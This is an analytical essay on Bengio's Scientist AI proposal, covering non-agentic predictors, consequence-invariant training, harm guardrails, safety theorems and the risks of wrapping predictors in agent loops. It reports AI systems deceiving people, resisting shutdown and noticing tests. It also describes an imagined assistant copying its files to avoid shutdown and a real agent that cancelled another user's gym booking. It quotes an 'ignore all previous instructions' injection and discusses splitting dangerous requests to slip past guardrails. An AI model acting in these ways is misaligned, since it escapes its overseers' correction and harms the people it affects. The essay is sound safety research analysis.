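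Experiments haven't settled whether training a system only to predict can make it behave harmfully. The same paper lists reports from 2024 to 2026 of AI systems that deceived people or acted to preserve themselves, including a 2026 study in which systems resisted shutdown when they had not completed their objectives. It also cites work from 2025 and 2026 which found that models can sometimes detect when people are testing them, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. But after learning to predict text, most of these systems were trained further on people's approval or on results. The reports are therefore good evidence that the usual way of making AI products can lead to such behaviour, but weak evidence that prediction alone does. A fairer test would compare the same network before and after the further training, in the same situations.

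### Predicting what an agent would write

A text predictor can behave like an agent without any goal that lasts beyond the text. Given a story in which an AI assistant learns that engineers will switch it off tonight, the predictor will continue the story the way such stories usually go. If the assistant resists in 2% of similar texts, an accurate predictor will write about resistance 2% of the time. This is only fiction unless a developer has connected the output to a computer, in which case the next line may be a command that copies the model's files to another machine.

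More accurate training makes this worse because the predictor imitates more faithfully. The same happens when people ask a predictor for a future research paper and it imitates an AI author.

*Safety from Honesty* argues that training on approval strengthens any human drives, such as self-preservation, that a model has picked up by imitation. What people write about AI may also affect how models behave. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) cites *Alignment pretraining*, a paper from the same year whose title states that discussion of AI causes "self-fulfilling (mis)alignment". If that is right, stories about AI systems that turn on their makers can help produce such systems, and developers could get better behaviour by changing the mix of training texts.

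A record of a model resisting shutdown doesn't show whether the model was imitating text it was trained on or pursuing a goal of its own. An imitated goal should disappear when the text changes, for instance from a story about a threatened AI to a weather report, while a goal of the network's own should show up across many kinds of text. The cause is also hard to identify when chatbots agree with their users, as they tend to do. A model could have learned this by imitating people who flatter each other, but training on user approval also rewards it. *Safety from Honesty* cites 2026 research on the harm this agreement can do when a model endorses the dangerous beliefs or plans of psychologically vulnerable people.

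The most promising remedy is a predictor that judges statements instead of continuing texts, which is the goal of Scientist AI. Given the statement "this assistant will copy its files", it returns a probability without copying any files.

### Accurate answers in the wrong hands

An accurate predictor that has no goals and imitates nobody could still help its owner seize power. The owner might ask how likely each of 50 generals is to support a coup, which judges would give way under pressure and how neighbouring countries would respond, and more accurate answers would help the owner make a better plan.

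Karnofsky's main fear in 2011 was that someone would misuse such a tool. In a published exchange with Tallinn, he described what he would do with it if he were greedy and unethical. He would ask it for powerful weapons and a way to take over the world, but he would not let it rewrite itself, because that would be dangerous for him too. He expected a week's head start to be plenty, so the first reckless person to switch on such a tool would probably win. He thought the tool would be safe with a well-meaning owner, particularly one willing to let other people set limits. Tallinn agreed that someone might use it to take over the world, but added that the person could easily destroy the world by accident, through a bug or an ambiguous question.

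In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) also considers a rogue machine a less basic danger than the power, and the easier access to dangerous technologies, that superintelligent AI would give people. He argues that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. This objection also applies to building predictors first, since the first product would be a trustworthy adviser on almost any subject, including weapons.

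The usual safeguard against misuse is a guardrail that checks answers as well as actions. This should stop many customers, though some will split a dangerous plan into questions that look harmless one by one. It can't stop the company itself or a thief who copies the model, because whoever controls the surrounding software can remove the guardrail. *Safety from Honesty* excludes deliberate misuse by people from its argument.

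People can misuse agents too, and an obedient agent would carry out a harmful plan as well as write it. But an agent that cared about people in general might refuse to help its owner with a coup. An honest predictor has no such concern, so any refusal has to come from the software around it or from the people who control access.

### Which of these dangers training can remove

Changing how a predictor is trained can remove a danger that comes from what the training rewards. It has much less influence on the effects of an accurate answer, which depend on who asks, who reads the answer and what they do next.

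| Source of harm | Can training remove it? | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that steers the reader | Yes, as an incentive, if no reward depends on the reader's reaction | Somebody or something still has to choose a short explanation |
| Forecasts that gain accuracy by causing events | Yes, as an incentive, if only unread forecasts or past events count | Developers can bring it back by keeping whichever model did best after release |
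| Imitation of agents | Probably, if the system learns to judge statements instead of continuing texts | Any use in which it still writes in an agent's voice |
| Goals inside the network | Only in part, by not rewarding them | Aims that rarely affect an answer, which tests can miss |
| Published forecasts that change events without any incentive | No | People have to decide what to publish and how |
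| Misuse | No, and greater accuracy makes it worse | Control over who may ask, and over the people who own the system |

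## How would Scientist AI train a predictor that has no goals?

Scientist AI is an attempt to remove the dangers created by what training rewards. In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues outlined it without equations as a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gave the design a mathematical form in the summer of 2026. Bengio led this work at LawZero, a Montréal non-profit where he is scientific director.

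The central part of the formal version is a neural network called the Predictor, which receives a statement and any context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montréal on 1 January 2030. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that developers could keep today's networks and training techniques, and change only how they present the data and what the training rewards.

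### Keeping claims apart from facts

Suppose Company X announces that its new home battery is safe. A text predictor trained on the announcement becomes slightly more likely to write such sentences itself. Scientist AI adds a step before training that rewrites the sentence as a record: "Company X stated on 3 March 2026 that its home battery is safe." This record is true even if the battery is unsafe, so whether the battery is safe remains a separate question. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, explain the step with a similar company claim.

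This step, called contextualization, sorts everything in the training data into two kinds of record, each with its own syntax. A factual statement reports a direct measurement, a program's output, or a proven mathematical result. Everything else is a communication act, which reports that somebody said something and gives the source, place and date. Even a scientific theory counts as a communication act, so the Predictor does not have to accept the current consensus. This also works for sentences that are neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", because "Bengio said 'Hello!'" is either true or false. It works for moral claims too, since people can agree on who made a claim even if they disagree about whether moral claims can be true.

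Instructions get no special treatment either. If a web page contains the hidden text "ignore all previous instructions", the Predictor receives only a record that somebody wrote those words. LawZero therefore expects many of the tricks people use against chatbots to fail, though it says the question needs more study.

*Safety from Honesty* lists what the rewriting step must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that existing language models could label who said what and pick out some well-established facts, with a little human oversight. Bengio replied that this was the plan. Labelling errors could be serious because no later step is certain to catch them. If the language model labels the company's claim that "the battery is safe" as a fact, the Predictor will learn it as settled truth.

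### From records to a probability

The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior. Let D be the records, P₀ the prior (the probabilities before anyone looks at the records), x the context and y the statement in question. The target is

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D)

The prior is broad and favours theories with short descriptions. The records then raise the probability of theories that explain them well and lower the probability of the others.

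The company's claim shows how this works, with invented numbers. Say that 80% of such batteries are safe, and that a company calls its battery safe 99% of the time if it is and 90% of the time if it isn't. After the announcement, the probability that the battery is safe is

(0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 81%

The claim barely changes the probability that the battery is safe, because the company would probably have made it even if the battery were unsafe. Suppose a factual record then shows that 3 of 200 batteries overheated in a laboratory test. If this result has a 2% chance with a safe battery and a 40% chance with an unsafe one, the probability of safety falls to about 18%.

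Next, a hundred newspapers repeat the announcement. They probably copied the company, and once the theory includes this, their reports barely raise the probability above 18%. If each report instead counted as independent evidence as strong as the company's own statement, the probability would rise to more than 99.9%.

A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes explanations of this kind. Given a question, it suggests a few hidden facts that would help to answer it, such as "the newspapers copied the press release" or "the company knew about the test". The Predictor then estimates the probability that each is true. Whenever somebody has claimed something, the Explainer must include the claim itself among these hidden facts, so Company X's announcement always raises the question of whether the battery is safe. This gives the Predictor practice at judging truth in subjects such as history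 or psychology, where almost all the data consist of what people said.

The hidden facts also help with new questions. Suppose somebody asks whether the company will recall the battery within a year. The Predictor can answer directly, which is fast but may be unreliable, or it can reason through the Explainer's suggestions. If a recall has a 2% chance when the battery is safe and a 45% chance when it isn't, the answer is

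0.18 × 0.02 + 0.82 × 0.45 ≈ 37%

Real questions involve too many hidden facts to add up this way, so the system samples several small sets of them and averages the results. It can show these sets to the user as an explanation.

Training can use the same arithmetic to correct the Predictor. If its direct answer about the recall is 5%, that answer and its other probabilities can't all be right, and the training objective penalizes the mismatch. *Safety from Honesty* requires an objective that reaches zero only when every answer matches the posterior, but it does not choose a particular one.

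All of this depends on the network learning the ordinary meaning of "the battery is safe", rather than "most people would call the battery safe". The researchers expect it to learn the ordinary meaning because that explains more. A single fact about the battery can account for the laboratory test, the customers' complaints, the insurer's prices and the same reports in other languages, whereas a fact about what people would say doesn't explain the test result. This argument is good for batteries, where measurements exist, but weaker for questions such as what a politician intended, where nearly all the evidence is what people have said. The researchers list this expectation as an assumption and propose testing it with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask what is true or what somebody said.

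### What consequence-invariant training forbids

Training is consequence-invariant if no training signal depends on what the Predictor's answers cause after release. The requirement covers the objective, the rule for adjusting the network and the rule for choosing between saved versions of it. None of them may reward, penalize or rank a Predictor for the actual, predicted or desired effects of its answers. Developers therefore may not:

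- train the Predictor on whether users liked an answer, or on whether a plan based on it worked;
- train it to prefer answers that prevent harm, since that would also give it a stake in what happens;
- release several versions, see whose forecasts came true, and keep the best.

If developers kept whichever version forecast best after release, that selection could spread the panic in the bank example. They therefore have to choose between versions by how well each one accounts for the fixed set of old records.

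Developers may still ask the Predictor what an answer would cause, because forecasting consequences is only another prediction. If a published forecast leads a regulator to recall a battery, developers may also add the recall to a larger set of records and later train a new Predictor on that set. The new Predictor would have to explain the recall like any other event, and its training would not reward it for an earlier version's part in causing it.

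Commercial pressure could bring the forbidden signal back between training runs, because companies usually keep the training methods whose products sold well. *Safety from Honesty* rules out letting results after release shape the selection of future Predictors. A company would therefore have to ignore customers' reactions when deciding how to train the next one, which would be hard to keep up for long.

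The formal definition relies on symmetry. Take two futures that are equally likely given everything known about the past, and swap them wherever they occur. Call the swap σ, and let Q(t) be the Predictor after t steps of training. Training is consequence-invariant if every such swap leaves its probabilities unchanged:

P(σQ(t) | σQ(t−1)) = P(Q(t) | Q(t−1))

In a simplified version of an example from the same work, a counter starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step. A Predictor forecasts the chance that it will go up, and publishing any forecast between 25% and 75% makes that forecast true. The Predictor could drive the counter towards +10 by forecasting 75% whenever it is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. Every forecast would be accurate, so a test of accuracy could not distinguish this Predictor from one that always forecasts 50%. A mirror-image Predictor would drive the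 counter towards −10, and training that treats mirror images alike gives no reason to favour either target.

The symmetry does not protect against driving the counter back to 0, because that is its own mirror image. The researchers also acknowledge that outsiders would find it hard to confirm consequence-invariance from a system's behavior. Confirming it would require inspecting the training process.

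### When the guardrail withholds an answer

The Predictor always returns a number, and the scaffold around it decides whether anyone sees that number. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely a certain harm is if the answer goes out, and how likely it is if no answer does. The designers describe the harm in ordinary language, for example "somebody uses this battery to start a fatal fire". With p₁ for the first probability and p₀ for the second, the scaffold withholds the answer if

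ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) ≥ α

Each term on the left is the log-odds of the harm, and α is a threshold that the designers choose.

Suppose a user asks whether the battery would explode if he sealed its vents, and answering would raise the chance of the harm from 0.1% to 0.4%. The log-odds would rise by 1.39, from about −6.91 to −5.52. With a threshold of 1, the scaffold prints "noprediction" instead of the answer. The scaffold does release an answer of 18% to the original question, whether the battery is safe, because that answer would probably make a fatal fire less likely and the rule counts any decrease as zero.

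A threshold of 1 means that an answer may multiply the odds of harm by up to about 2.7. The results are not always what a designer would want:

| Chance of harm without the answer | Chance with the answer | Rise in log-odds | Result with a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.69 | Release |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.39 | Withhold |
| 1 in a million | 4 in a million | 1.39 | Withhold |
| 30% | 50% | 0.85 | Release |

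The answer in the last row is allowed even though it adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, while the answer above it, which adds only three in a million, is blocked. Designers could fix this by also limiting the rise in percentage points, or by using a much lower threshold when the risk is already high.

The rule treats not answering as the safe choice. That is reasonable for a question about sealing vents, but less so when a doctor needs to know what dose to give a patient who is getting worse. *Safety from Honesty* leaves such cases to separate analysis.

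Small risks can also add up. Ten answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.9 would all pass a threshold of 1, but if their effects added up, they would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to about 89%. The scaffold can help by giving the Predictor the history of earlier questions, and the researchers suggest dividing a fixed amount of allowed risk among all the answers. They have not worked out how to do this, and their safety argument assumes that the total risk stays acceptable when the answers come from the exact posterior.

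### The safety theorem

The guardrail is only as good as the Predictor's own estimates of harm. If training produced a Predictor that underestimated harm in just the right places, the scaffold would release its dangerous answers. The main theorem limits the chance of that. It calls a Predictor dangerous if its guarded answers, over the whole period of use, would raise the log-odds of the chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering at all. At every step of training,

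P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The two factors, R_shell and C_bad, are defined by sorting all possible Predictors into bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. Among untrained networks with random starting values, some fraction in each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad is the most by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction in any band.

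After training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is an average over the bands, so it has the same upper bound. The proof doesn't show that either factor is small.

How reassuring the result is therefore depends on R_shell and C_bad, which nobody has measured. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, meaning that training makes dangerous Predictors at most 1,000 times more common, the chance of getting one is at most one in a million. With the same R_shell, the limit is one in ten if C_bad is 100 million, and the theorem gives no useful limit if C_bad is a billion.

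*Safety from Honesty* argues that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Its example is a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. For 100 healthy users to be severely harmed, the Predictor might have to wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the networks in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

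The researchers present this only as an illustration, and the assumption of independence is doubtful because one flaw can cause thousands of errors. Suppose one network in a million fails to recognize harm that builds up slowly. That network would wrongly approve all 10,000 messages, so R_shell could be no smaller than about one in a million. With a C_bad of 1,000, the limit would be one in a thousand.

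Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee protects against anything a randomly initialized network could not do except by incredible luck. But an untrained network is harmless because its answers are useless, so its harmlessness is no evidence that danger is rare among very capable predictors, which the theorem requires. R_shell also covers the bands with low loss, whose networks predict almost as well as a fully trained one. Random starting values would practically never produce such a network, so nobody can sample a few and count the dangerous ones.

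The case for a small C_bad is that training has nothing to aim with. Consequence-invariance removes any direct signal about which Predictors cause harm. Training could still favour dangerous ones by accident if danger went along with something it does respond to, such as the ability to plan. An appendix puts the limit for each band in a sharper form, which simplifies to

P(dangerous) ≤ exp(K + M − S)

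S measures how rare dangerous Predictors are in the band, K measures how much the training signals accidentally reveal about where those Predictors are, and M accounts for the number of harmful patterns and any bias in the starting networks. The researchers expect S to grow with the enormous number of possible questions, but K to grow only with the number of errors that have to be coordinated. If S were 10,000 and K and M together came to 1,000, a dangerous Predictor would be practically impossible. But the researchers acknowledge in the same appendix that if the objective barely penalized the harmful errors, S could fall below 1,000 and the limit would disappear.

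The researchers offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, the Predictor eventually will be too. This matches the claim in the 2025 design that more computing power should make Scientist AI safer. But the result describes the end of an ideal training process, and developers have to stop training before then.

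### Proved, assumed and left out

LawZero announced the work as a mathematical case for safe AI. In the press release, LawZero (2026) also calls it a formal case that rests on assumptions, and not "an absolute guarantee". The parts have very different standing:

| Part of the case | Standing |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved from the definitions |
| P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if some finite C_bad exists |
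| C_bad and R_shell are small | Argued informally; nobody has measured either |
| Training approaches the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
| Factual statements keep their ordinary meaning | Assumed |
| The posterior itself is safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |
| A program can rewrite the sources correctly | Required, with no algorithm yet |
| Honest mistakes from too little data or computation | Left out |
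| Misuse, hostile questions and deliberately slanted data | Left out |
| Agents built on the Predictor, and several Predictors interacting | Left out |

Leaving out honest mistakes matters because the theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimates, not by what would really happen. If no record contains evidence that the battery gives off a poisonous gas, even the exact posterior won't reflect the danger, and a Predictor that recommends the battery to thousands of people will still count as safe.

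LawZero writes that its training produces "neither sycophant nor schemer", but that it doesn't give the Predictor moral goals either. The Predictor can estimate whether an action breaks a moral principle without having the goal of following that principle.

### Objections to the training method

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that training on human data brings back the problem of a model that can play malicious characters. The researchers' answer is the rewriting step, which has the Predictor explain a liar's words instead of continuing them. But they also claim that the Predictor keeps all of a language model's abilities. Somebody could ask it for the probability of each possible next word in a text, pick a word using those probabilities, and repeat. This would recreate an ordinary text predictor that can play malicious characters. The rewriting step therefore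 works when people ask the Predictor what is true, but the scaffold has to restrict its use for generating text.

The post's main theoretical objection is that observation can't establish causes without added causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they say one thing causes another. The critic answered that a system relying on such assumptions would be an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist. But the data also include the results of many experiments, and the formal design lets the scaffold look things up, run programs and pass the results to the Predictor as context. The design forbids training the Predictor on the effects of those actions. This restriction could leave the Predictor behind systems that explore freely, as the post predicts, but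 the experiments with search tools suggest that much of the benefit comes from the information itself.

The critic also imagines asking how to cure cancer and getting a list of steps that includes building an agent. The Predictor can't write such a list, because it only returns probabilities. But a scaffold could, by generating a thousand plans and keeping the one with the best predicted chance of a cure. That plan might well involve a powerful agent. The researchers reply that any such search would take place in readable code with explicit safety checks. This makes the search easier to inspect, but the guardrail would still have to judge whether the plan is dangerous.

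A harder objection is that the network's answers may not reflect everything it has worked out internally, which alignment researchers call the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer helps because it must state the hidden facts it proposes in ordinary language, and the probabilities of those facts affect the final answer. A false but plausible explanation would be inconsistent with the Predictor's other probabilities, and training would penalize the inconsistency. The researchers concede that this solves only part of the problem, because a hidden process could still distort the few estimates that the guardrail relies on. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes long schemes harder, but the same distortion could be built into the network and appear every time.

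The posterior might also come to favour a theory in which a hidden, malicious agent produced the data. The researchers argue that this would make the system more cautious, because the Predictor would predict that the agent will do harm and the guardrail would then withhold more answers. People could also find the theory by asking the Predictor how it explains its data. Both arguments depend on the Predictor reporting the theory honestly, so they hold for the exact posterior but are less certain for a network that only approximates it.

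### Experiments so far

No published experiment has tested a trained Scientist AI Predictor. The only experimental paper listed on LawZero's research page in late November 2026 was about existing language models. Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues blanked out some of a model's internal numbers, or added random noise to them, while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from three families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes blank out numbers like this during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use the disturbance to recognize that it is being trained. That possibility is a reason to distrust good behaviour in tests of current models, but the experiment doesn't show that a Scientist AI Predictor would work.

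Bengio told 80,000 Hours in the spring of 2026 that the first version would be "a scrappy system" that probably would not meet all the conditions for the mathematics to apply. He still expected it to be good enough for a guardrail. The formal design requires a Predictor trained only on rewritten data from the start. A cheaper test would be to train an existing language model further with the new objective, but that model would already have learned to imitate people. *Safety from Honesty* treats such a test as possible evidence that the approach is safer and reasons more accurately, not as the real design.

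Researchers could also test the theorem by training many Predictors from different random starts, grouping them by loss, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that R_shell is not small. The search could miss dangerous Predictors, so finding none would be only weak evidence that R_shell is small. Researchers could also check whether anything that training responds to, such as the size of its corrections, predicts which Predictors in a group are dangerous. If it did, C_bad could be large.

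Wiblin reports that critics expect the approach to be less solid in practice than in theory, and fear that it will arrive too late to matter. Bengio accepts that LawZero has to persuade people with small demonstrations first. The most useful demonstration would be to train two models of the same size on the same sources, one in the usual way and one as a Predictor, and compare their accuracy and how often they tell users what they want to hear.

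## How is a predictor turned into an agent, and does its safety carry over?

Turning a predictor into an agent takes very little code. In May 2011 Tallinn warned of the "inherent instability" of a powerful system that only answers questions, because somebody might connect it to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal, deliberately or through a bug. In the example he gave in the emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn published, the master program keeps asking which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. With a predictor that returns probabilities, such a program could look like this:

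```
repeat:
    for each action in possible_actions:
        chance = predict(goal is achieved, if we take this action)
    execute(action with the highest chance)
    record(result)
```

Suppose a hospital runs this loop to keep its computers free of known security flaws. Each night the loop lists the possible actions, such as installing a patch, restarting a server or waiting until Sunday. It uses the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to leave the network without known flaws by morning, carries out the action with the highest probability, and records the result for the next round.

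The predictor does the same work as before. The goal of a flawless hospital network comes from the loop, not from the predictor's training. If switching off the patient monitors raised the chance of a flawless network from 98% to 99%, the loop would switch them off, because its goal doesn't include patients' safety. It would do this even if every probability were exactly right.

The second stage of staged development is therefore easy to build but hard to make safe. The difficult part of planning is predicting what an action will lead to, which the predictor already does. But the argument that the predictor is safe relies on its training favouring no outcome over another, so it doesn't cover a loop built to bring one about. The predictor can remain honest after the change, so people can still ask it what the loop's next action would do to the patients. Somebody has to make sure that the loop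 runs the same query and stops if the answer is bad.

Karnofsky thought that adding such a loop would probably turn his tool into an agent. He pointed out, however, that a program that can only send data may achieve less than a well-funded person with a working body. That is a fair point about a program with only a network connection, but a program that also had a bank account could hire people to do physical work.

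### Veto, planner or new agent

The least ambitious design leaves an existing agent as it is and uses the predictor to veto its actions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this is the short-term use he has in mind, since companies already run agents they can't fully trust. In Lu and Bengio's example, the agent's scaffold proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service, or open a new flaw. The surrounding software compares these estimates with limits that people set beforehand, and can then let the installation go ahead, ask for another check, refer the decision to a person, or fall back on something safer.

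With a veto, people have to trust the predictor's estimates of harm and the software that enforces the limits, but not the agent's goals. An agent much more capable than the check may also come to propose actions that the check wrongly approves.

Lu and Bengio also leave it to people to define harm, set the goals and limits, and list the decisions that need a person's approval. A case they take from ABC News reports shows how much such a list must cover. An Australian asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that it could cancel other people's reservations in the booking system, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. The user immediately told it to undo this, but it couldn't. A guardrail that checked only for deaths, injuries and large financial losses would have allowed the cancellation.

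A planner uses the predictor's answers to choose actions as well as to block them. Bengio starts by asking how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Wiblin reminded him of critics' earlier objection that his predictor would be too easy to turn into an agent this way. Companies want agents, so Bengio now wants to use that ease to build them while preserving the predictor's safety.

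The wording of the question put to the predictor matters a great deal. Suppose installing the patch at once has a 95% chance of meeting both goals and a 4% chance of harming a patient, while waiting until Sunday has a 90% chance of meeting both and a 0.1% chance of harm. A planner that maximizes the chance of meeting both goals installs the patch at once, despite being 40 times as likely to harm a patient. The planner therefore needs a separate limit on harm that works as well as a veto would.

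A planner also needs a better definition of harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that defining harm well enough to withstand optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Its argument can work with an imperfect definition because only the guardrail and the risk analysis use it. But when a planner compares plans, it ignores any harm that the safety goal leaves out, so it ranks a plan that saves an hour by causing such a harm above a slower plan that avoids it.

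*Safety from Honesty* presents a theorem that limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, but the theorem does not cover agents built on the predictor. Bengio said in April 2026 that similar mathematics could provide guarantees for an agent if developers changed how they train the predictor. He described this as recent work that he had not talked about much.

In the third design, the predictor advises people who are designing a new agent, which has its own training. The predictor proposes ideas, ranks experiments and looks for flaws. Karnofsky has doubts about switching on an AGI whose safety rests on an untested theory, even if experts have checked the theory, and the predictor's advice would have to be good enough to overcome those doubts.

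Once the new agent is running, its behaviour depends on its own training, and the predictor's honesty no longer protects anyone. Before release, the designers also have to decide what counts as harm in situations they haven't seen.

| Design | What people have to trust | Who defines harm |
|---|---|---|
| Veto over an existing agent | The predictor's estimates of harm and the software that enforces the limits | Whoever sets the guardrail's list of harms, which they can revise at any time |
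| Planner made from the predictor | Estimates of harm and of success, the wording of both goals, and the search for plans | Whoever writes the safety goal, and every gap in it affects which plan wins |
| New agent designed with advice | The advice, the designers' own checks, and the new agent's training | The designers, before release |

Developers could combine these by putting a veto over a newly designed agent. That seems better than relying on the design alone, as long as the designers don't check their work less carefully because of the veto.

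### Why a proof of safety is hard to get

A proof that the new agent is safe would remove much of the need for trust, but Franco and Gershenson (2026) show in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no general method can provide one. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent that writes programs and runs them on an ordinary computer, whether the agent will ever run a dangerous program.

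Their proof uses an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. For example, the harmless program might test even numbers until it finds one above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. Mathematicians believe no such number exists but haven't proved it. Anyone who could tell whether this agent is safe would know whether the number exists, and a method that worked for all agents would have to answer every question of this kind. If designers limit the agent's memory and running time, a method exists in principle, but Franco and Gershenson show that it would be impractical in general.

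The title overstates the theorem. Designers need a proof for one agent, not a method that works for every agent. They can choose an agent simple enough to analyse, or forbid it from running unchecked programs. A guardrail can also block any program it can't classify, though it would then block many harmless ones. The theorem is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers a universal safety test, but it doesn't rule out a proof for a particular agent.

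### Asking what a winner would do

Another way to make a planner is to ask the predictor what a successful agent would do next, and then do it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) explains why even a perfect predictor can make a poor agent when used this way.

In one example, an expert trader can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall, and profits from every trade by buying before rises and selling before falls. A predictor trained on records of these trades, without the trader's private knowledge, correctly learns that a profit follows each of the expert's trades. An agent that copies the predicted trades buys or sells at random, expects a profit either way, and loses half the time. Its expectation is wrong because it treats its own decision to buy as evidence that the share will rise, which was true only of the expert's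 decision.

The other example is a card game with three rounds, in which a player picks a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time whatever happens next, and any other sequence loses. The predictor learns from players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who start with a diamond go on to pick two more, so among the winners

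P(diamond first | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

An agent that copies the predicted winner therefore starts with a heart two times out of three. But if it had started with a diamond, it would also have picked diamonds in the next two rounds and won. It avoids the best opening because the players in the records usually failed to win after starting that way.

Douglas and colleagues prove that retraining the predictor on the agent's own games fixes both problems. In the card game, the share of predicted winners who start with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5, and approaches 1. But retraining this way reinforces whatever actions led to a win, which is the kind of signal that consequence-invariant training excludes. Retraining is the obvious way to make the agent more capable, but it would remove the main reason to think that the predictor has no goals.

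Bengio's question avoids some of this trouble because it is about what would happen if the agent took a certain action. A predictor can answer it without treating the action as a clue about who chose it. In the card game, the loop can query the predictor about whole plans, such as "If the agent picks three diamonds, how likely is it to win?" The predictor can give the answer, 100%, without retraining. The loop has only eight plans to compare here, but in a game of twenty rounds it would have more than a million, which creates a different kind of risk.

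### Acting on the most worrying plausible theory

The predictor may be relying on a false theory of the world, whether it vetoes actions or chooses them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a limit on harm that holds even when nobody knows which theory is true.

The argument starts with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. If the committee votes on whether an action is harmful, that member may be outvoted. If the committee instead uses the highest probability of harm that any member gives, the true probability can't be higher, because the member with the correct theory gave the true probability.

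Real theories are not equally plausible, so the method also accounts for each theory's probability given the data. Here is how it might work for the hospital's patch, with invented numbers. The harm is that patient monitors stop working.

| Theory | Probability that the theory is true | Chance of harm if it is | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch works as its maker claims | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
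| It slows some machines | 25% | 3% | 0.75% |
| It conflicts with the monitors' old software | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| It restarts the monitors' server | 5% | 60% | 3% |

The average chance of harm is the sum of the last column, 6.35%. A guardrail that used this average with a limit of 10% would allow the patch. The cautious guardrail instead uses the 60% estimate from the theory with the largest product, the one about the server, so it blocks the patch.

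The reason this limits the true risk fits in two lines. Let P(τ) be the probability of a theory τ given the data and h(τ) the chance of harm if it is true. Call the true theory τ* and the theory with the largest product τ′. Then

P(τ′) × h(τ′) ≥ P(τ*) × h(τ*)

With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable one, so P(τ′) is no larger than P(τ*). The inequality can then hold only if h(τ′) is at least h(τ*), so the true chance of harm is no higher than the one the guardrail uses.

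This proof assumes that each piece of data comes independently from the same source. An agent breaks that assumption because what it does tonight changes what it observes tomorrow. Bengio and colleagues therefore give a second bound for data of any kind. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total probability of that theory and all those above it. It then uses the highest chance of harm among those it kept. In the table, an α of 0.2 keeps the top two theories and gives 3%, an α of 0.1 keeps three and gives 20%, and an α of 0.01 keeps all four and gives 60%.

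The true chance of harm stays at or below this figure at all times, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, provided that

α < δ × P₀(τ*)

where P₀(τ*) is the probability that the true theory had before any data came in. The condition works because the true theory's probability is unlikely ever to fall very far. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, it never drops below δ times its starting value, so the true theory stays among those the guardrail keeps.

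But nobody knows what starting probability the true theory had. If it was 1% and the designers accept a 5% chance that the bound fails, α has to be below 0.0005. If it was one in a million, α has to be below one in 20 million. If the true theory was not among those considered, its starting probability was zero and no α is small enough. This is a serious problem for anything as complicated as a hospital, because every theory people could write down would leave something out. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations.

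As long as the hospital's incident log is correct, "a patient came to harm" and "the log shows that a patient came to harm" fit the data equally well. A guardrail with a small enough α keeps both theories. If either theory counts breaking the log as harmful, the guardrail can block an action that would break the log, even if that has never happened before.

### The price of caution

A small α also keeps theories that few people would take seriously. One might be that patches are harmful only on the night before a full moon, which the data can't refute if no patch has been installed on such a night. A guardrail that uses the highest estimate of harm from thousands of theories like this will block almost anything.

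Bengio and colleagues measured this effect in a simple game with ten levers. Each lever has up to ten features, and its average payoff is the number of those features that also appear on a hidden list. If a payoff exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. Otherwise the game lasts for 25 pulls. The agent's goal of high payoffs therefore conflicts with its safety, much as a company's pursuit of profit might. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each guardrail and setting.

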